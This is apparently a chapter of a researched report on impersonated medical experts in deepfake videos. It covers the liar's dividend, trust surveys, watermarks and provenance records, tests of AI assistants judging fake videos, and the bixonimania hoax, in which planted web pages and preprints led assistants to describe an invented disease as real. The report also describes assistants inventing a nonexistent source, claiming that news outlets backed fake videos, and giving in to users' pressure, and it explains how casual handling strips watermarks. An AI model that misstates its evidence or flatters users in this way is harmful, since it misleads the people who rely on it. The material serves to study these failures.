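Suspicion can be sensible where fakes are common, as among the Korean health videos. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the calculation for a recording that has passed a check. With p as the share of recordings that are fake, and leaving signed recordings aside, it becomes

probability that an accepted recording is genuine = (1 − p)H / [(1 − p)H + pF]

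Replacing H and F with the shares of genuine and fake recordings a listener rejects gives the same probability for a recording that sounds fake. The table applies both calculations to the 2026 audio players.

| Share of recordings that are fake | Sounds genuine, and is | Sounds fake, but is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 91% |
| 30% | 84% | 54% |
| 50% | 69% | 34% |
| 80% | 36% | 11% |

When fakes are rare, sounding fake is a poor reason to reject a recording. If one recording in twenty on a channel is fake, nine in ten of those that sound fake to this listener are genuine. Four in five of the Korean videos with an apparent expert were fakes, so even a convincing doctor in them would be fake more often than not.

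Nobody knows what share of the doctors who appear online are fake. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgery, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). But this is one expert's estimate for all kinds of content, so it is weak evidence that a hospital's own videos are as likely to be fake as real.

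A genuine recording can also lose credibility when other people's recordings carry provenance data, a signed record or hidden watermark that shows where a file came from. Some publishers already attach this data, and once most genuine recordings have it, a missing signature becomes evidence of a fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which 90% of genuine recordings have a signature and 30% of all recordings are fake. An unsigned recording that gets past a strong detector is then genuine only 69% of the time. A doctor who films honest advice on an old phone that can't sign recordings would therefore be easier to doubt.

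### The liar's dividend

A dishonest speaker can exploit the remaining doubt by calling a real recording fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit to the speaker the liar's dividend. If the real Dr Hale had recommended the supplement on camera and later faced a complaint, she could claim that the video was fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea on politicians in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Each participant read about a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing, though in two of the experiments some watched it on video instead. In the main comparison, some participants then saw no response, while others saw a false claim, attributed to the politician, that the story was fake. The claim either stressed that nobody can tell what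 is true any more or blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how far they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

For written stories, the lie raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when it stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents, pooled across experiments. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Support rose even among people who backed the other party.

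Claiming that a video was fake mostly failed to raise support, with no significant gain in three of the four tests. The exception was the version that blamed opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after national elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest that heightened party feeling may explain this gain, or greater familiarity with deepfakes, since the share of people who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment. They also point out that the video claim had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a stronger claim than denying a written story.

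Two further results make the dividend look less like a product of deepfakes. First, claiming misinformation beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its 0.06 advantage over a plain denial was not statistically significant, and politicians could deny things long before voice cloning existed. Second, it is unclear how far people believed the lie. Three of the experiments compared it with silence and found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. In a fourth, belief was 0.33 standard deviations lower after the lie than after an apology, but an apology admits that the story is true. The fifth compared the lie with silence again, but used a clearer question and only written stories. There, the lie reduced the share of people who believed that the politician had really said the words from 44% to about 35%.

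The video tests are from 2021 and 2022 and may be out of date. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer test, run in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, mostly students. Participants watched genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring through a speech, with the suggestion that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first politician's leadership was rated 4.39 by those who read the deepfake claim and 2.97 by those who read the apology. For the second politician, the ratings were 4.07 and 3.01. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the footage had been manipulated.

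That is a large effect, but the comparison exaggerates how well the lie works, because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk and no group saw the politician stay silent. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that the lie's effect on whether people believed the video was manipulated accounts for 0.20 of the total difference of 1.22, or about a sixth. Most of the rest could be the damage done by confessing. For one of the politicians, people who read an apology gave an average answer of 4.09 on whether the video was manipulated, where 4 meant undecided. On average, they were unsure about real footage even after the person in it had apparently admitted what it showed.

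None of these experiments used a doctor or scientist. Politicians have loyal supporters who want a reason to disbelieve a scandal. Most doctors don't, although viewers who like Dr Hale's message might behave similarly. Experts probably more often face the reverse problem, in which a doctor truthfully says that a video is fake and needs people to believe it. Schiff and colleagues remark that public figures who rebut real deepfakes may find no "truth-teller's dividend" either. If viewers believe what they see over what the speaker says about it, as most of the video tests suggest, a denial from somebody like Taylor-Robinson may do little to persuade people who have already watched the clip.

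### Trust in scientists as a group

If fakes were turning many people against real experts, surveys might show it. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. People rated scientists highest on competence (4.02), followed by integrity (3.58), concern for others (3.55) and openness to feedback (3.33). While 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 57% thought most of them were honest. Cologna and colleagues add that high trust is not always warranted and that some groups have good historical reasons to trust scientists less. The survey predates the current video generators, so its figures serve as a baseline.

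The newest American figures are similar. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* found that 77% of adults were at least fairly confident in October 2025 that scientists act in the public interest, compared with 76% a year earlier and 87% in April 2020. The gap between Democrats (90%) and Republicans (65%) is much larger than recent year-to-year changes.

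The question about medical scientists is more relevant to impersonated doctors on video. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of respondents with at least a fair amount of confidence in medical scientists fell from 89% in April 2020 to 78% in December 2021. In the four surveys since then it has stayed between 78% and 80%, and it was 79% in October 2025. Almost all of the fall came during the first two years of the pandemic, before cheap tools for cloning voices and generating video became widespread, and confidence held steady as those tools spread.

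Steady confidence in medical scientists doesn't show that fakes do no harm, because the survey question is about the motives of medical scientists in general. A person could think very well of them and still refuse to believe that any given doctor on a screen is real. O'Neill describes this gap between attitudes and judgements. Confidence also changes for reasons other than impersonation. In Pew Research Center's surveys, confidence in all eight groups it asked about, including the military and business leaders, fell between 2020 and 2023. In February 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders* (2026) found a wide gap in confidence between the two groups, so a fall in trust in health agencies may reflect opinions about their leaders. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, reports that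 much of the loss of trust concerns particular politicised topics, and that it is still disputed whether generative AI raises or lowers trust overall.

### The missing link between fake experts and real ones

No study discussed here shows that seeing fake experts lowers people's trust in real ones. Baydili and colleagues reviewed the research on medical deepfakes and found few experiments on how synthetic clinicians affect audiences. They list trust in the physician and in the health system among the outcomes that future studies should measure. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that health deepfakes gradually wear down trust in medical institutions.

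The most relevant result in that paper comes from a population survey, in which people who often saw health misinformation on social media had 1.66 times the odds of distrusting the health care system (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.48). This result covers all kinds of health misinformation, most of which doesn't require impersonating a doctor. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already distrust hospitals may follow accounts that post more misinformation.

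Experiments on deepfakes have mostly measured trust in the media rather than trust in experts. Schiff and colleagues found that the false claims did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found no effect either. *After Deception* (Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou, 2025) tested 951 participants to see whether falling for a deepfake changes how credible people find audiovisual media in general and how able they feel to tell real from fake. Those outcomes are closer to the question, but people can lose trust in videos and still trust experts such as cardiologists as much as before.

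The experiments in *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) come closest to a test with an expert's message. American adults watched an actor explain how viruses work, and the data were collected in 2023. In the third experiment, 14% of those who saw the unaltered recording said it had been digitally altered, and another 39% did not know. Across all versions, including the deepfaked ones, people who thought the video was altered found it less credible (r = −0.40). In the first experiment, adding a ghostly double image to the recording cut its credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7, although the words were the same. A real doctor with a bad camera might lose credibility in the same way.

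These results make it plausible that fakes lead to distrust by making people suspect that genuine videos are altered and then discount their content. They don't show that fakes caused the suspicion, because Wegmann and colleagues did not vary how many fakes people had seen beforehand. The correlation may partly reflect people who found the explanation unconvincing and then decided that the video must be altered. The researchers also didn't ask participants afterwards what they thought of virologists.

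The pilot study *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* found that people who had come across deepfakes before rated an AI-generated doctor 5 to 10% higher on usability, trust and engagement than people who had not. This is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing deepfakes made people more distrustful. But the avatar was openly artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a real doctor, and people who have seen more deepfakes may like new technology more.

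A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether impersonation makes people doubt genuine doctors. Researchers could show one group a video of a cloned doctor and then reveal the deception, while a second group sees no fake. Both groups would then judge a new mixture of genuine and fake videos and rate their trust in doctors generally. The genuine videos are needed because, if every video were fake, people who had simply become more suspicious would seem better at spotting fakes.

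## Whether an assistant can tell if an expert really said something

People who judge recordings by eye and ear often mistake fakes for real recordings and real recordings for fakes, so the man with the video of Dr Hale has good reason to ask an assistant instead. An assistant can look for evidence that he would probably not gather himself, such as a hidden watermark, the footage the faker started from or a statement from her hospital. In tests in 2026, assistants did best when that evidence was easy to find. Without it, they often said fakes were real and occasionally called genuine footage artificial.

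### What the assistant receives

If the man uploads the video file, the assistant gets the picture, the sound and any record of origin still attached. A screenshot of Dr Hale lacks the sound, the movement and that record. If he only describes the video, the assistant can look her up and check the claim about the supplement, but it has no recording to examine.

A link is the easiest thing to send, but the assistant may not be able to open the page or process the video. If it gets only the caption, or other pages that mention the video, it can still write a fluent answer about the speaker, so the man would have to ask what it had examined.

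According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, people who want Gemini to check files must sign in and upload them one at a time, and a video must be under 90 seconds and no larger than 100 MB. Fake videos long enough to earn TikTok's payments are already close to that time limit.

### Signed records and hidden watermarks

Many companies use a format called Content Credentials, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), for the signed records in provenance data. When a camera, editing program or AI generator that supports the format saves a file, it records which tool made or changed the file and when. It also computes a short fingerprint of the contents, then signs the record and fingerprint with a secret key. A program can then check who signed the record and whether the contents still match the fingerprint.

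According to Google Cloud, the check fails if someone replaces a cardiologist's voice using a program outside the scheme, because the contents no longer match. It also fails if hospital staff trim a genuine video with such a program, so a failed check can mean that the voice was cloned or only that the video was shortened. A successful check identifies the signer, but the viewer still has to decide whether to trust that signer.

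Google DeepMind's SynthID is a watermark that changes the pixels or sound of AI-generated content too slightly for people to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company uses both signed records and watermarks because a signed record holds more detail, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July. Google had already marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May, according to Tarre's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026).

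A model that only looks at a picture doesn't seem to benefit from a SynthID watermark. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) showed Gemini some generated portraits with the watermark and others that they had passed through a second image generator to disrupt the watermark. Gemini was about 10% less accurate on the marked portraits. The researchers suggest that the watermark may hide visible flaws, but the second generator may also have added flaws that made its versions easier to spot.

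Ordinary handling of a file can remove its signed record or its watermark. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test of a video from Sora, OpenAI's since-discontinued video generator. The download button kept the signed record, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without one. ChatGPT also wrongly reported that a video with a signed record had none. According to OpenAI, uploading, editing or converting a file can remove the record, and heavy cropping or compression can damage a watermark.

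Even an intact mark is useful only to a tool that can read it. Gemini reads Content Credentials from approved products. Other companies now use SynthID, but Gemini recognises it only in content from Google's own tools. OpenAI's public checking page looks for OpenAI's marks in images, audio files and PDFs, but does not accept video. If a faker had made Dr Hale's voice with OpenAI's audio tools, Gemini would not recognise the watermark. The man would have to extract the sound from the video and upload it to OpenAI's page, and most people would not know to do that.

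Not finding a watermark is weak evidence that a video is genuine. Suppose that 20% of fake doctor videos have a mark the tool can read, and that genuine videos have none. Since 80% of fakes would also come back unmarked, an unmarked result multiplies the odds that the video is genuine by 1/0.8, or 1.25, which would move the man from even odds to 56%. If only 2% of fakes had a readable mark, he would learn almost nothing. Nobody knows the real percentage, and fakers can lower it by choosing tools that add no marks.

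OpenAI's page gives no conclusion when it finds nothing. Google's help page is less careful. It says that a missing SynthID mark means Google's AI did not make or edit the file, but also says that many alterations can make the mark undetectable.

A mark that the tool does find can mislead in the opposite direction. OpenAI warns that its marks show only that one of its tools processed a file, whether to generate all of it or to make a small edit. A real cardiologist who used AI to clean up the sound of her talk might end up with a marked file, and an assistant that reported "AI detected" without explaining this would push the man towards rejecting a real talk. More detailed results help. Google says that Gemini scans a video's sound and picture separately and names the segments where it finds the watermark. Marked sound over an unmarked picture would fit a cloned voice added to real footage,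 although it would also fit an honest translation.

### Judging the picture and sound

Without a readable mark, an assistant can still judge whether the lips, lighting or voice seem artificial. In January 2026 the media analysis company NewsGuard tested how well Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised AI videos with and without a visible logo. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes the test. NewsGuard's analysts used Sora to make 20 videos that presented false claims from NewsGuard's database, then made a second version of each by removing Sora's moving logo with a free online tool. They uploaded both versions to each assistant and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per assistant for each version.

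| Assistant | Failed without the logo | Failed with the logo | Said it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

Besides missing visual flaws, some answers gave viewers an extra reason to believe the fake. ChatGPT and Gemini both said news sources supported a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. Grok attributed one video that still had its Sora logo to "Sora News", which does not exist.

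NewsGuard tested only fakes, so the failure rates don't show how well the assistants tell fakes from real content. NewsGuard also counted a refusal to answer as a failure. But OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, so by OpenAI's account ChatGPT should have said it couldn't tell. The assistants rarely admitted this, so such replies can account for only a small part of the failures.

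Gemini did much better when it had a watermark to read. Chomnalez and Marchl gave it five images from Google's generator after removing the visible logos, and it recognised all five. This small test suggests that the hidden watermark helped Gemini much more than looking for flaws did.

Models do somewhat better on still portraits. Salamon and colleagues tested six models on 50 genuine photographs and 350 generated ones, including professional headshots like those a fake doctor might use as a profile picture. GPT-5.2, which The Decoder presumes was behind ChatGPT in NewsGuard's test, was right 78.8% of the time. The other five models scored between 57% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Portraits from Gemini 3 were the hardest, and the six models averaged 50.4% on them. These scores combine genuine and generated pictures, so they don't show how often the models rejected a real person.

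An assistant's explanation may not help the man decide whether to believe the assistant. One of the researchers checked the reasons the models gave for their verdicts on ten of the pictures. Even the wrong verdicts had coherent reasons based on things visible in the image. If a model gives sensible-sounding reasons whether it is right or wrong, the man can't use them to tell which it is.

Software built only to detect fakes also struggles with recordings of people talking. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) reports tests of such detectors on recordings of people and of AI agents that looked and sounded like people. The lowest equal error rate was 23% for sound and 33% for video, meaning that the best detectors missed that percentage of fakes when their thresholds were set to wrongly flag the same percentage of genuine recordings. By the formulas given earlier, these rates correspond to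 a d′ of about 1.5 and 0.9. The video detector was therefore about as good as the 2026 players of Müller and Choong's audio game, though the two faced different recordings. An assistant that passed the man's video to such a detector would gain some evidence, but far too little to establish whether the video was genuine.

Human fact-checkers also use evidence besides detector results. When Science Feedback examined videos of doctors it had found on TikTok, the commercial detector Hive Moderation generally rated the speech as probably AI-generated. Staff also identified the real doctors shown in the videos. Two of them, Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, host a podcast called "Talking With Docs", which had warned its Facebook followers about the fakes that January. An assistant could have found that warning without analysing the video.

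### Searching for the original

When no warning exists, the best evidence is often the original footage. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models with web search could find that footage and explain how it had been altered. The 222 doctored videos covered nine kinds of manipulation, including swapped faces. To make the test hard, the researchers excluded any AI-altered video that GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro could recognise by sight.

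Each model looked at frames from the video, worked out what event they probably showed and searched for other recordings of it. It then compared those recordings with the video it was checking, and searched again if it could not explain the manipulation. Its instructions were to leave anything it suspected was fake out of its searches, because searching for the false story tends to bring up more copies of it. For Dr Hale's video, that means searching for the room and the event before searching for the supplement.

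GPT-5.5 did best overall, finding 61% of the false points in the videos and fully explaining 43% of the videos. Face swaps were much harder. GPT-5.5 found 11% of the false points in them and fully explained only one of the 24 videos, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 31% and fully explained five. Three researchers with video-editing experience and web access fully explained only 37% of a smaller set covering all kinds of manipulation.

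Yu and colleagues also tested three of the models on 60 genuine videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 16.7% of them, compared with 5% for each of the two Claude models. Gemini may therefore have scored better on face swaps partly because it is more likely to call any video altered. False alarms were more common on everyday videos and product reviews, perhaps because the models mistook routine cuts for tampering. Many genuine health videos have routine cuts too, so the models might also wrongly flag those.

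The models also did better on topics with identifiable events or named people, so a real professor at a conference should be easier to trace than an invented doctor in an invented clinic. They tended to stop searching once they had found the source video, without working out what had changed. This mistake could be serious with a cloned expert, because an assistant might find that the professor really did speak on that stage and take the original video as proof that the fake is genuine.

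This test did not include the kind of manipulation used on Taylor-Robinson, which replaces a speaker's words but keeps the speaker's own face. The models it tested are also no longer the newest. OpenAI's latest is now Astra, which may search better than GPT-5.5 did.

### Full Fact's trial

The most realistic evidence comes from fact-checkers who asked assistants about claims that were circulating at the time. In February 2026, Full Fact began testing models just before and again after it published each fact check. For each check, reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask and sent it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) through the companies' APIs, the interfaces for software developers.

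In the first five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before its articles appeared and six afterwards. Several entries cover more than one model. Of the 33 earlier errors, 14 involved accepting an AI-generated, edited or otherwise fake picture or video as real, and ten placed real footage at the wrong event. In the case closest to an impersonated expert, Grok accepted as real an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, responding to criticism of the government.

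Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error when it identified genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and it repeated the mistake after Full Fact published its article. The footage did have a false caption, so a user who believed Gemini would have been right to distrust the post, but for the wrong reason. Earlier, Grok had falsely claimed that a video of a rally shared by London's Metropolitan Police showed a protest from 2020. Assistants can therefore wrongly reject footage even when it comes from an official source.

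Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from its 39 errors. It also chose claims it was already checking, most of which were false. The models therefore had few chances to mistake something genuine for a fake, so the fact that a model called genuine footage AI-generated only once doesn't show that such mistakes are rare.

The companies disputed how well the trial represented ordinary use. OpenAI objected that the API is not the typical ChatGPT experience and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Both objections are reasonable if the aim is to measure how well ChatGPT can check a file. But many people, like the man with the video, have only a link, so a test with links is relevant to them.

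Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation, but 3.1 Pro, the one that misjudged the market fire, was from the newer one. Google also said that its own retest on the Gemini website had "consistently debunked" the same claims. However, Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles were already online. The retest shows that Gemini could reach the right answer once a fact check existed, but it is little evidence of how Gemini would have answered on the first day. X did not respond to Full Fact's request for comment.

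### What changes once somebody has published a debunk

Publishing the fact checks often helped. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window or had misread a Green Party campaign video gave a correct answer afterwards. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described an AI-generated image of Earth as real, although Grok and another Gemini model now cited Full Fact and got it right. In an answer about the mayor of New York, Grok corrected one error but introduced another by saying he was not the mayor.

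Fact checks can also help an assistant confirm that something is real. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reports that after a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, some posts claimed that genuine footage of the school came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. The Persian-language fact-checking organisation Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings when users asked. By 8 April Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages. This count doesn't show how many of the answers were correct, and ASL19 notes that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material.

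An assistant can use a fact check only if it can access the page. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. If a hospital's website blocked these programs too, an assistant might miss the hospital's warning that someone had impersonated one of its doctors.

Assistants seem to do considerably better on falsehoods that other people have already exposed. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, using questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. But a new clone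 of a little-known cardiologist would not yet have been exposed.

An assistant's answer may also depend on the day it is asked. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 factual and civic questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases the models were clearly inconsistent. Those were text questions, so the study doesn't show how much verdicts on videos vary, but it suggests that two people who ask about the same video on different days could get different answers.

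### The Taylor-Robinson video, step by step

The fake video of Taylor-Robinson shows how much an assistant could have known at each stage. Suppose a viewer had asked about it in August 2025, while it was spreading on TikTok.

| Step | What it could have shown in August 2025 | Could it settle the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Look for provenance data | Perhaps a mark from the tool that changed the voice, if one survived TikTok | No, though a mark on the sound alone would be a strong clue |
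| Judge the lips and voice | A rough probability | No |
| Look up the speaker | A real professor of children's public health, speaking about menopause | No, but it gives a reason for doubt |
| Search for a debunk | Probably nothing about this video | No |
| Find the original talk | The same stage and gestures with different words | Yes |
| Ask him or his university | A denial | Yes |

The original recording was the most useful thing a search could have found, but it might have been hard to trace. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) says the talk was about the north-south health divide, while the *Guardian* report in the AI Incident Database says it was a 2017 talk on vaccination. An assistant that searched for the wrong subject could have missed it, so the speaker's name and the event would have been safer search terms. In Yu and colleagues' test, the best text search found 60% of the source videos,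 while a reverse image search with Google Lens found 26%.

If the assistant found the recording, it would then have to compare the words spoken in the two videos. Taylor-Robinson's face, clothes and surroundings were all real, so still frames might look almost identical apart from the mouth.

Without the original, the mismatch between his field and his subject was the best evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors speak outside their field in half of faked endorsements and a tenth of genuine ones. The mismatch would then multiply the odds of a fake by five, so a viewer who started at even odds would now think a fake 83% likely. The same reasoning would count against a real dermatologist who gives sound advice about blood pressure, so the mismatch justifies suspicion but can't show that the endorsement is fake.

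The lack of a published denial would have been very weak evidence that the video was genuine. If fact-checkers had exposed one in fifty such fakes by then, finding no debunk would multiply the odds that the video was genuine by only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Answering "there are no reports that this video is fake" would be accurate but very misleading, because it suggests that someone had checked the video and found it genuine.

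In July 2025 the French newspaper *20 Minutes* reported deepfakes of prominent French people that linked to the same supplements company, and in August the British radio station LBC reported similar videos of Michael Mosley. Neither report was about Taylor-Robinson, but a link to the same company would have been a good reason to suspect his video too.

Full Fact published its investigation on 5 December 2025, 116 days after Taylor-Robinson first heard about the videos. The assistants in Full Fact's later trial often improved once they had a fact check to cite. But TikTok had already banned the account by December, so such an improvement would have come too late for everyone who saw the video there.

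The best-supported answer in August would have been that the professor is real but works on children's health, that fakes with links to the same company were circulating, and that the video was probably altered. It would also have listed the checks that had failed or never happened, such as opening the video or finding the original talk. This answer is more useful than a standard warning that any video may be a deepfake, because it gives a probability for this one. To be certain, the viewer would have had to contact the university.

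## Which claims and sources assistants believe

Even if the man with high blood pressure had proof that the real Dr Hale recorded the video, he still wouldn't know whether to take the supplement. To help him decide, an assistant has to judge whether the claim is correct and whether specialists agree with it. A faker can influence that judgement without a convincing face or voice, by getting the right words into the text that the assistant works from.

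### Where an assistant's view of a claim comes from

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, so its answers tend to reflect what that text repeats. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2007, so fake medical pages can affect models that companies train months later. NYU Langone describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm. For a model trained on a trillion words, that is ten million words, or about a hundred books. One seller's blog would fall far short of that, but a group of sellers using a language model could write that much cheaply.

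Many assistants also search the web while they answer, so a page can influence them on the day it goes up. If a search finds the seller's site, an invented interview with Dr Hale and two blogs that copied it, the assistant has four pages that agree but, by Goldman's reasoning, only one source.

The user's own message also affects the answer. Language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) studied medical sycophancy using prompts in which a user disputes the model's answer, mentions their own role and repeats a false claim. In some versions the user also cites a recent study from an invented journal, or says that several leading experts and an invented organisation's guidelines support the claim. The man could unintentionally apply much the same pressure by replying that a cardiologist has said otherwise.

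The claim reaches the model as text, so the words "Dr Hale, cardiologist" look the same whether they came from a medical register, a seller's caption or the man's memory. The model has to work out from the context how much to rely on them.

### The invention of bixonimania

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease to show her students how a false claim travels through this system. They called it bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly discolours the eyelids and makes the eyes sore. She described the plan in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She linked the disease to a university, because universities rank highly as sources, and to a named researcher, because she thought a person at a credible institution would count for more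 than a company. She also mentioned it in several places to make it seem better supported.

The researcher was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, who had an AI-generated portrait and a position at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California. Neither the university nor the city exists. The team published two blog posts about bixonimania, the first on 16 March 2024. It then published two preprints (papers put online before peer review) on 26 April and 6 May.

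They made the papers easy to recognize as fake. Izgubljenovic's name roughly means "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, and the ending "-mania" is used in psychiatry, not for skin diseases. The second preprint's title includes the phrase "an RCT with an r-BS design". According to its methods section, the entire paper is made up and its 50 participants do not exist. The authors thank Professor Ross Geller, a character in the television comedy *Friends*, and colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise. They list the Galactic Triad and a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, as funders.

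In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it. ChatGPT helped users work out whether their symptoms matched the condition. According to the Argentine newspaper La Nación (2026), the AI search engine Perplexity estimated that it could affect one person in 90,000. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, but others had mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

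Osmanovic Thunström says that the assistants first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, asked about screen time once she had ruled those out, and suggested bixonimania only near the end. Few people with sore eyes would persist that long, but those who did would probably be the most eager for a name for their problem.

The dates suggest that web search was largely responsible for the assistants' answers, although Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment as a lesson about training data. The answers came within weeks of the first blog post, which would be very fast for a company to collect new pages, train a model on them and release it. The first preprint appeared in the last days of April, so any answer from earlier that month could have drawn only on blog posts. If search was responsible, someone promoting a fake Dr Hale would not have to wait for a new model either.

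### How a journal made the disease more believable

Bixonimania entered the peer-reviewed literature in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in Mullana, India. Patients with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time, and those with severe ones averaged 6.6 hours. In discussing this result, the paper described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint. The invented disease fit the screen-time finding well. The journal, *Cureus*, printed the preprint's full title in the reference list, including the phrase "r-BS design".

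Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made the assistants more likely to treat the disease as real, since a peer-reviewed journal now named it. By Goldman's reasoning, the citation should not have made the disease more credible, because the dermatologists had taken it from the preprint. But their paper looked like a second source, and a better one than the preprint.

The paper stayed in the literature for 16 months before the journal retracted it. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the journal acted after *Nature* contacted it. In *Retraction* (30 March 2026), the editor-in-chief cited three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and a loss of confidence in the work. The authors disagreed with the decision.

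Also in March 2026, *Nature* asked ChatGPT about bixonimania. ChatGPT called it "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it said the disease was real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. Several assistants answered correctly after *Nature* published its article about the hoax in April. As with Full Fact's articles, this doesn't show that assistants had become better at judging claims, because they could now find a well-known article about the hoax. Testing whether they had improved would require a new invented disease.

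The experiment has other limits. The accounts of it quote individual answers but don't report how often assistants accepted the fake disease, and they don't compare bixonimania with a real rare disease. Bixonimania was also an unusually easy lie to plant, because no doctor had ever had a reason to write that it was false. By contrast, a great deal of published medicine contradicts Dr Hale's claim that a supplement can replace blood pressure tablets. The hoax is better evidence of how assistants might treat Dr Hale herself, because probably nobody will have written that she is invented either.

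An assistant that dismissed every condition known only from a preprint would avoid this error, but it would wrongly tell patients with a real, newly described illness that the illness did not exist. The evidence supported a more limited answer, that the only sources were two blog posts and a preprint by researchers at a university of which there was no other record.

### Hospital notes, Reddit posts and appeals to authority

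A much larger study, published by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, measured how often models accept false medical claims. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that they sent more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports more than a million prompts and nine models. A commentary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center also gives the larger numbers and adds that some of the models were specialised for medicine.

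The false claims came from three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted into each, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked. The researchers presented each claim once in neutral wording and ten more times, each with a different kind of faulty argument, such as circular reasoning or an appeal to authority. If every model saw all 11 versions, each model judged about 15,500 claims. The researchers recorded whether the model accepted the claim and whether it pointed out the faulty argument.

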